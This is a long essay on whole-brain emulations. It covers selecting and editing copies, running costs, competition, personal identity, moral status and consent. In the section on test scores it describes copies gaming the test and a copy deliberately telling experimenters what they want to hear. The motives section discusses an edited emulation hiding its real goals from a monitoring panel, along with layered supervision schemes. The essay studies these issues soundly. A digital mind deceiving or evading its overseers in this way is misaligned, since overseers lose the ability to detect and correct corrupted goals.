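### Why a good score might not mean a better mind

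Some effects would take subjective months to appear. Antidepressants often need weeks to work, and a change that sharpens attention might also disturb sleep or learning in ways that aren't obvious for months. Faster computers would shorten the experimenter's wait, but each copy would still have to live through the same length of experience. Mennen saw an advantage in this, because other emulations running at the same speed would have plenty of time to watch what the experimenters were doing.

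Tweaks may also interact. Two that each improve concentration could together produce mania, or the second might add nothing. A catalogue of 1,000 tweaks contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, so nobody could test every combination. Developers would have to guess which tweaks were likely to interfere with each other, and guessing well requires some of the understanding that trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

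Selection also favours copies that exploit weaknesses in the test. Hanson used a contract lawyer as an example in 1994. If experimenters score copies of this lawyer by the number of contracts reviewed in an hour, a copy that has stopped reading footnotes will do very well. The more copies the experimenters try, the more likely the top scorer is to have found such a shortcut. An intelligent copy could also cheat on purpose. It remembers volunteering for the programme, can guess that the experimenters will keep only one copy, and may say whatever it thinks they want to hear.

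An improvement found on one person might fail on another, since brains that behave alike can react differently to the same change. Shulman points out that the more such improvements depend on one person's peculiarities, the further ahead economically a group of copies of that person can get, because outsiders cannot easily use what the group has learned.

### What each copy would cost to run

Estimates of the computing power needed for one human emulation differ by a factor of more than 100,000, mainly because nobody knows how detailed a model neuron must be.

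| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons of the simplest kind, at 1,000 operations each | about 10¹⁴ |
| Hanson's assumption in 1994 | 10¹⁵ |
| 86 billion neurons with realistic electrical behaviour, at 1.2 million each | about 10¹⁷ |
| A typical estimate in 2014 | 10¹⁸ |
| Neurons in five compartments, with every synapse updated at every step (2025) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
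| The same model, but skipping idle synapses and using less precise arithmetic | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |

The per-neuron and 2014 figures come from *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*. The five-compartment model is the more realistic of two reference cases that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse. Synapses account for 98% of that model's computation, which is why skipping the idle ones saves so much.

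After that saving, memory becomes the main constraint. The computer has to store the strength, connections and recent history of every synapse, active or not, which takes about 3 to 5 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them, with the lower numbers depending on compression. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour.

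Running the emulation faster than real time would spread that cost over more experience, but current connections between chips limit it to about five times human speed. The model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next step. At five times human speed, an hour of experience would cost between $8,000 and $40,000.

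The supply of chips rules out the largest searches for now. Running a million copies together would take 20 billion H100s, about 500 times the world's expected stock of equivalent chips at the end of 2026. A thousand copies would need half of that stock. Testing each of the thousand for six subjective months would take at least five weeks and cost between $35 billion and $175 billion. Giving all of them a one-hour test, and only the best ten the full test, would cost less than $2 billion in total. But the experimenter would then discard any change whose benefits take too long to show up in the one-hour test.

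Much cheaper emulations are possible in principle. If Hanson's 10¹⁵ operations were enough, and memory were not a constraint, 15 chips could run a mind for about $30 an hour, and the six-month trial of 1,000 copies would cost around $130 million. One way to reach that cost might be to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. It could reproduce a few seconds of behaviour fairly easily, but it might not change over months as the emulation would, and edits that worked on it might not work on the emulation.

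Cost also affects Salamon's main argument for making emulations before advanced AI, because it can limit how fast they run. Salamon reasons that a project with a four-year lead, running emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, would have four thousand years of thinking time to make AI safe. At five times human speed, the same lead would give it twenty years.

### Adjusting motives in small steps

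Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes using trial and selection on motives as well as abilities. Designers of an AI must find a way to give it human values, but an emulation would have them from the start. Experimenters would try to improve those values a little, or at least avoid spoiling them while making the emulation more intelligent. Bostrom suggests using simulated psychoactive drugs, and expects experimenters to develop better ones because they could easily repeat trials and directly reach any part of the brain.

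Bostrom suggests having unchanged emulations judge the changed ones to catch mistakes. Developers would first give a new enhancement to a small group. A panel of emulations without it would study the group, and other emulations would receive the enhancement only if the panel found that it had not corrupted anyone's motives. Any emulations whose motives had been corrupted would get no further enhancements and would lose any say in important decisions. Abilities would rise through many small steps, each checked by minds only slightly less capable than the ones under review.

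Bostrom admits several weaknesses. The panel can validate its tests only on minds of ordinary ability, yet has to use them on minds smarter than any it has seen. A changed emulation could hide its real goals while the panel is watching, so the monitoring would have to continue indefinitely. He imagines doing this with a hierarchy in which each layer of supervisors is half the size of the layer below. The layers add ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on to the original workforce, so supervision at most doubles the computing required. A project with a large lead could accept that, but one in a close race might not. Moral objections could also delay experiments on motives more than work on ability, so emulations could become very capable before anyone had learned to adjust their goals.

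One reader of the book objected that brains are robust only against problems that animals have always faced, such as ageing, injury and changes of hunting ground, whereas editing a digital brain would disturb it in ways that no ancestor encountered. The reader suggested that a couple of pills or a very small tumour might have ended Gandhi's pacifism. The crab experiments support only part of this objection, since the circuits also tolerated some conditions that no crab meets in the sea, but nobody can tell in advance where such robustness stops.

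The objection is more serious for motives than for abilities. An emulation whose memory or speech has been damaged by an edit will fail a test within minutes, but one made slightly less honest may talk and work as well as before. Small steps help only when the panel can detect the harm from a single step, and a long series of changes, each too slight to notice, could still produce a different character.

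Another reader doubted that drugs are precise enough for the purpose. Much of the concern about AI is over subtle differences between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. A drug that corrected such a difference would need a very specific effect, and anyone who could design it would probably understand values well enough not to need an emulation.

A person's general level of happiness may be easier to set. *Superintelligence*, quoted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), argues that operators could easily adjust it with the equivalent of drugs or surgery, so emulations' living conditions would be a poor guide to how they feel. But making an emulation happy would not ensure that it had good motives. A cheerful emulation could be as dangerous as a miserable one, and might be less likely to complain if something had gone wrong.

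Making emulations more loyal could also weaken other traits. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that genes and culture have long been shaping people to fit into loyal teams. If people are already close to the best balance, making them much more loyal would reduce something else, perhaps mental agility. An experimenter who selected for loyalty alone would not notice that loss.

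### Engineering if redesign stays hard

If edits remain crude, the most valuable engineering decision would be whom to scan. Choosing among people uses the same arithmetic as choosing among edits, but every candidate already has a working brain, and people vary widely. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the best of 1,000 people scores about 49 points above average. If the selection test has a correlation of 0.5 with the ability an employer wants, the expected advantage in that ability is about 24 points. Editing would take 15 rounds to produce the same gain in the earlier example.

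Hanson expects this kind of choice to determine who makes up the population. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. The first scans, which destroy the brain, are of people at the peak of their careers. Later scans are of young people, who learn better.

An employer would teach one emulation a trade and then copy it, as a software company writes a program once and sells it many times. Ten years of study at 2,000 hours a year takes 20,000 hours of running time, which is only 20 hours per copy if the employer makes 1,000 copies. Hanson also expects employers to want trainees who vary as much as possible, because the employer keeps only the best one, and the table of expected gains shows that a wider spread is likely to make the best one better. He expects them to want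 workers who hardly vary at all, because every worker has to do the job.

In 1994 Hanson expected firms to charge well above the cost of running a copy, to recover what they had spent on training, and to worry about piracy. Thieves who stole a single copy of an emulation might make millions more and force them to work as slaves. Fear of this could make emulations reluctant to travel as data, or to let outsiders test and improve them.

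Developers would probably add to the catalogue of tweaks slowly, starting with effects that doctors already know from drugs. A careful firm might sell each tweak with a list of the people and jobs it had been tested on, the other tweaks it conflicts with, and the length of its longest trial so far. If something went wrong, the firm could restore the emulation from its last good save, but the emulation would lose whatever it had learned since.

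Experience would also be hard to combine. If one copy of a lawyer spends five years on tax and another on patents, it may be impossible to merge them into one lawyer who knows both. Overcoming Bias criticizes Shulman's plan, in which a single central emulation sends out short-lived copies, on these grounds. What the copies learn disappears with them, and one version trained for every job may do each one worse than a specialist. Firms would have to choose between many specialists that diverge and one standard version that learns slowly.

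If Hanson is right that minds eventually become inflexible, age would limit how long any line of copies stayed useful. Firms would then save young versions and train new copies of them when a trade changed, paying for the training each time. A tweak that kept an old mind flexible might be worth more than any tweak that made a young one slightly faster.

Such an industry would not be economical at present prices. At $8,000 to $40,000 for an hour of experience, an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional at $200 an hour, and AI systems can do much of the same work for far less than either. Early emulations would therefore be more useful for research, or for tasks that need a particular person's memories or judgement. Hanson's labour market and the enormous searches that Shulman describes would require much cheaper hardware or much simpler models.

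### Competition if redesign becomes easy

If people learned to make large changes reliably, emulations might not resemble human beings for long. Salamon warns that once people begin editing, brains "can become inhuman fast". *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* hypothesizes that emulations able to change themselves would quickly choose to become something else. Some probably would, but many people like being who they are, and an emulation that kept its original values would have a reason to refuse changes to them. The hypothesis is more plausible for a population as a whole than for each member, because the few who accepted changes might multiply faster than the rest.

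In Shulman's account, once wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a line of copies that is even slightly more productive than its rivals can spend its surplus on more copies, while the rivals only break even. A line that earned a surplus of 5% a month and spent it all on new copies would grow about eighteenfold in five years. This growth would eventually push wages down further, until its rivals could no longer pay their rent.

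Firms in this position would accept risks that a single person would refuse. If a change raised output by 10% but drove 2% of copies mad each month, a firm could restart the lost copies from a save and still gain almost 8% in output. Changes that gradually altered the emulations' values would appeal to it even more, because they would not reduce output at all. Shulman fears that competition could spread such changes until the population had lost everything that earlier humans and emulations cared about.

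Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that emulations could get most of the gains from cooperation through property rights, contracts and trade, without anyone's values being rebuilt. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they existed, including being ended when they could no longer pay their way. This counters the claim that emulations would have to become devoted members of a superorganism to compete. But they would still have an incentive to adopt risky edits that raise output, since a contract protects an emulation's interests only as the edited copy understands them.

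Competition between countries would put the same pressure on a law against dangerous edits. If an emulation economy doubled every few weeks, as Shulman thinks possible, a country that allowed the edits could soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them. Shulman proposes joint inspection, in which teams of copies from each side would watch for violations and regularly be reset to a saved state, so that their loyalties could not drift and they could not carry secrets home. The inspectors themselves would have to remain unedited, or at least each side would need a way to check that nobody had tampered with them.

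## Whether an edited emulation is still the same person, and what it is owed

Sandberg and Bostrom rank survival of the original person as the highest level of success for an emulation, but set it aside as too hard to test. Someone who pays for a scan in the hope of living on can't ignore the question, and neither can a court that has to decide whether an emulation with a scanning fault and fifty edits still owns the original person's house.

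### What survival would take

A perfect match doesn't make an emulation the original person. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even though the twin would have the same thoughts and feelings. Theories of personal identity differ on what else survival requires.

According to biological theories of personal identity, a person survives only if their brain or living body does. An emulation is therefore never the original person, regardless of scanning errors or edits. These theories also give no clear answer about whether the emulation itself survives an edit, because it has no living body to preserve.

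Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity among memories, beliefs and other mental states for a person to survive. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. Under these theories, an emulation would be the original person if the scan destroyed the brain, but not if the brain lived on. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something outside the person. Imperfect copies make this difficulty worse, because a damaged emulation could be the original person for ten years, then stop being so when a laboratory started a more accurate one from the same scan.

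The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers, argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both patients wake with that person's memories. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. Parfit held that the original person still has a relation to each of them, which he called R, and that R is what matters.

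R has two parts. Psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, where "strong" means at least half as many links as people normally keep from one day to the next. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being six, but she is psychologically continuous with that child because strong connections link each day of her life to the next.

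Chalmers applies these ideas to Dave, whose brain survives his upload. It seems natural that biological Dave should keep Dave's possessions and that digital Dave is a copy. But if digital Dave isn't Dave, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make him Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is Parfit's suggestion that Dave survives as both, though this makes it harder to explain why only one of them should keep the possessions. Chalmers leans towards counting destructive uploading as survival, but would hesitate before trying it.

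### A series of small differences

Chalmers also imagines engineers replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. No single replacement seems to kill him, which suggests that he survives all 100. Anyone who disagrees must say either that replacing some tiny part of a brain can kill a person or that survival comes in degrees.

Dave's mind works the same way throughout. A series of edits is a harder test because it changes the mind itself. Suppose each edit removes a random 1% of an emulation's remaining links to the scanned person. After n edits, the emulation keeps 0.99ⁿ of them.

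| Number of edits | Links kept from the previous version | Links kept from the scanned person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 69 | 99% | 50% |
| 230 | 99% | 10% |
| 460 | 99% | 1% |

If continuity is the test of identity, an emulation edited in many small steps is still the original person. Chalmers similarly thinks it reasonable to hold that a person survives if engineers overhaul their mind one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, even if the final mind has a completely different architecture.

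This condition doesn't limit where the series of edits can end. An operator could gradually edit an emulation of Anna until it exactly matched an emulation of Ben running on another machine. Continuity would imply that Anna had survived as a mind that remembers only Ben's life. Parfit discussed a similar series that turned him, step by step, into Greta Garbo. He concluded that in the middle cases there may be no answer to whether he survives, beyond the facts about how much of him is left.

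Connectedness is the more useful measure for editing emulations, because it falls as the changes add up. A panel that compared each version only with the one before, as in Bostrom's plan for adjusting motives, could approve all 460 edits. To notice the loss, it would also have to compare each version with the first. Some loss is normal, since people forget most of their lives and change their minds. The panel would therefore have to decide how much faster an emulation may change than a person ordinarily does with age.

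Scanning errors form a different kind of series. Suppose a laboratory makes one emulation with a single error, another with two, and so on up to one with 460. The last emulation never lived as any of the others, so no chain of small changes connects it to the scanned person. It has only its direct links to that person, and if each error removes as many links as an edit does, 1% of them remain.

Two emulations could run identical software even if one reached that state through years of edits and the other through a single bad scan. On a continuity view, the edited one may be the original person and the badly scanned one probably isn't, though neither could tell from its own memories which it was. Some philosophers would accept that survival depends on this history, strange as that seems, because one way to resist Chalmers's argument is to say that the intermediate stages carry identity from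 one system to the next. If only connectedness matters, the two emulations are equally close to the original.

Most scanning errors would do far less harm. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that synapses missed during tracing could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. Families and courts treat someone with amnesia as the same person. If they accept that emulation preserves identity at all, they could reasonably treat an emulation with these memory errors the same way.

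### Whether it matters that somebody chose the change

Two emulations of a man who was afraid of dogs could both lose the fear, one because a tracing error cut the synapses that held it and the other because an operator removed the same synapses on purpose. The two minds would then match, and each would have lost the same link to the man. Neither biological nor psychological theories of identity give a reason to say that only one of them is him. But responsibility differs, because the operator intended the result and the scanning firm was at most careless.

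There is an exception if the man asked for the change himself. Carrying out an earlier intention is one of Parfit's direct links, so an edit he planned adds a link that an accident, or an edit ordered by his employer, does not. One link counts for little against hundreds of lost memories, but it could count for more if he had tried for years to become braver, because the edited emulation would be continuing something he cared about.

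Tracing errors fall more or less at random, while people who pay for edits will often want to change motives, habits and loyalties. An edit could therefore alter a person's character more than tracing errors that affected the same number of synapses.

### What people who preserve brains expect

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope that future technology can revive them. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. One question asked respondents whether emulation, done as well as possible, would count as revival for them. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves gave the answer they expected from someone they knew who had signed up.

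| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards revival | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be | 4 (18%) |

In total, 73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% at least leaned against it. The sample was small and came from conference speakers and professional networks, and people who work in this field are likely to be unusually hopeful about it. McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey, in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a poll of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere, in which 40.1% called this death and 35.2% survival. In a 2009 poll that Chalmers reports, 67% of philosophers who held a psychological view of identity answered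 survival, compared with only 12% of those who held a biological view.

The biostasis question was about an ideal emulation, so the answers provide little evidence about flawed or edited ones. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn what it was. An emulation's own opinion therefore can't settle whether the person survived. An operator could prevent the doubter's emulation from being distressed by editing out the doubts, but that would make it less like the original person.

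### Flawed and distressed early versions

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating emulated animals. As BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

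Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that early scans of human brains might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". It might be unethical to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store one and try to make a better version. In a 2013 talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said an emulation might have rights and yet have a life not worth living or be unable to say what it wants.

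Pausing an emulation forever is hard to distinguish from killing it. A laboratory that meant the pause as treatment would have to keep the original scan data, since nothing else remains of the brain, and set aside money to restart the emulation once a repair was possible. Laboratories would still be tempted to leave emulations in storage, because a paused emulation feels nothing and costs little. At the $8,000 to $40,000 an hour estimated for early emulations, a year of experience would cost between $70 million and $350 million.

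Making a better version would not settle what the laboratory owes the first one. Chalmers considers a case where scientists make a series of uploads from one preserved brain as scanning improves, and notes that an optimist could regard this as one person surviving several times. By the time a better version exists, the damaged emulation might have memories and friends of its own. It could also suffer, even if it didn't continue the original person. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist.

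Edits make Sandberg's principle harder to apply. The original brain is a good guide to what an accurate copy feels, but a poorer one after hundreds of changes. An operator might, for instance, remove an emulation's ability to complain but leave the pain. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that even a 1% chance that an emulation has interests like a human's would oblige its makers to justify treatment that might harm it.

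Linssen and Koene want clear rules on who pays when an upload has defects, or when years of running at too low a fidelity damage it. They also suggest a legal minimum fidelity, comparable to a human right, because cheap emulations could leave poorer people impaired or prone to mental disorders. A strict minimum would be hard to introduce at the start, though, because engineers might have to make emulations that fall short of it before they learn how to meet it.

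### Who has power over an emulation

An emulation depends on whoever controls its computer. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) follows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis in calling someone extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish, they can get it only from another party, and that party is free to withhold it. Emulations come close to meeting all three conditions, since people with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy them. Small children are about as dependent, but their dependence ends as they grow up.

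Chomanski uses a story to test whether it is wrong to create such a being. A genie offers Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child who is likely to have a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality, mood and intelligence at will, or kill the child instantly. Chomanski argues that accepting the offer is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, and wrong in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing the device.

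The obvious safeguards are inspections, ethics boards and licences for emulation makers. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child protection services, with digital inspectors who could examine a private computer and then forget everything except whether they had found a crime. Chomanski doubts that such bodies would work well. Interest groups might capture the licensing office, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. Several studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Sandberg would give emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption. Chomanski replies that the people enforcing these protections would be no more trustworthy than the people running the emulations.

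Chomanski prefers to protect emulations through competition. Emulations that earn money could hire protection agencies, or choose which country to belong to, and leave any that treated them badly. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a possible customer. This might work for a capable emulation whose operator lets it go, but it would do less for one edited to feel content with its owner, because that emulation would never look for another agency. An operator could also release one copy while secretly keeping a second. Chomanski expects agencies to search for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

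The plan would also not protect an emulation too damaged to make a contract. Chomanski concedes that the plan has the same problem with emulated animals, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect damaged human emulations, though it would give the people suing a financial interest in finding harm.

### Consent before and after an edit

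A person consents to a scan before it happens, but the emulation lives with the result. If the emulation is the same person, this resembles consent to surgery. If it is someone new, the original has made a decision on another person's behalf, as parents do when they have a child. One signature might also cover a thousand copies, each of which could come to regret it. Volunteers in medical trials can withdraw at any time, and an emulation needs the same right whether or not it is the same person, since it is the one that would suffer.

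Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves identity, people could hire a protection agency before being scanned. In the contract, they could list the edits they would accept and name who may stop an experiment if the emulation can no longer speak for itself.

Another problem is that edits can change the mind that has to consent. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company then adjusts her by trial and error over millions of years of her experience. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, changes some settings and tests her again, until she sincerely holds the values it wants.

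No volunteer is Emma's original, so none could consent on her behalf. She couldn't have consented to the process that made her agreeable, because it came before her agreement. Bradley and Saad add that her consent wouldn't be informed, since the tests depend on deceiving her about where she is. Her agreement at one stage also wouldn't show that she still agreed after the next drastic change. Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn that engineered consent is an unreliable safeguard. They would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it approved of its creation.

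An edited emulation's approval can still be useful evidence, depending on what the edit changed. The odds that an edit did good, once the emulation has approved of it, are

odds after approval = odds before × P(approves | edit did good) / P(approves | edit did harm)

Suppose an edit to working memory is as likely to have helped an emulation as harmed it, before we know whether the emulation approves. If 90% of the emulations it helps would approve, and 30% of those it harms, then approval raises the odds that it helped to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the edit instead makes emulations content with anything that happens to them, nearly all would approve either way, so approval leaves the chance at 50%.

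Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of the emulation watch the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The earlier version still has its old values, so its opinion counts for more. But the edited emulation may not want to be reverted, especially if it has lived for years since the edit. An early review would avoid this but might miss slow side effects. Alternatively, a veto could prevent further use of the edit without deleting the emulation that already has it.

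### The right to change oneself

The futurist George Dvorsky proposed in 2010 that emulations should have full access to their own source code, and that nobody should manipulate it against their will. An emulation with both rights could edit itself and refuse edits from others.

People already change their minds through study, therapy and drugs, and it would be strange to lose that freedom by becoming software. Bostrom and Shulman think emulations and other digital minds could use edits to break addictions, keep promises, cope with adversity and enjoy life more. Linssen and Koene note that some people would defend even directly stimulating the brain's reward centre as mental self-determination, though some operators might refuse to offer it.

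Bradley and Saad's story also suggests why the right matters for minds that others have shaped. Emma's makers give her an aversion to reflecting on her values. Bradley and Saad argue that she should have the chance to reflect on them and possibly change them, and that her treatment could become wrong if she came to reject it.

The right needs limits, mainly because some mistaken edits remove the wish to undo them. An emulation that makes itself fanatically devoted to a cause may never want to change back, even if its earlier self would have been horrified. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially any that could remove the will to reverse them. A waiting period and a saved earlier version would help. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about pressure from employers, governments, religious authorities and families. A worker has little real choice if refusing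 a loyalty edit means losing the hardware it runs on.

Copying also limits how well consent can protect emulations. An unusually compliant emulation might freely choose to stay compliant and to copy itself for any employer who asked. Bostrom and Shulman fear that this could produce an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented.

An emulation's right over itself also doesn't obviously extend to its copies. McKenzie and colleagues say that supporters of emulation disagree about deleting copies. Some hold that each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it is death. Others think memories are the main part of identity, so deleting a copy may sometimes be permissible if the memories persist. But even on the second view, a running copy would feel the effects of a painful edit, so another copy's permission isn't enough.

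### How duties depend on whether edits are reliable

While the effects of edits remain unpredictable, an emulation can consent only to taking a risk, like the first patients to have a new operation. Operators would owe it a saved state from before the edit, a way to stop, and care if the edit went wrong. Testing edits on large numbers of copies would injure many of them, and a good result for the final version doesn't make up for that. Bradley and Saad compare this to stealing from one person and then giving a generous gift to a stranger. Saving the failed versions would avoid destroying them, but would leave the operator responsible for more and more damaged minds. If teaching or rest would achieve the same aim, the operator has a strong reason not to edit.

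Reliable edits would make informed consent easier, because an operator could state the side effects in advance. They would also create new duties, because an operator who left an emulation severely depressed when a tested edit could cure it would be choosing to let it suffer. These duties wouldn't justify correcting every difference without the emulation's consent. Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic, because fidelity tests measure how closely it matches the original rather than how well it reads. The operator should copy the dyslexia and then offer to remove it.

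The danger of deliberate abuse grows as edits become more reliable. A government that could reliably make people loyal would have much the same power as Balthasar. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that an attacker could experiment on one stolen copy until they found a psychological weakness, then exploit that weakness in every other copy of the same person. Rules would have to cover who may order an edit and for what purpose, as well as how safe it is. An operator might blame bad luck if an unpredictable edit made an emulation cruel, but an operator who had ordered a reliable edit for cruelty would share responsibility for whatever the emulation did next.
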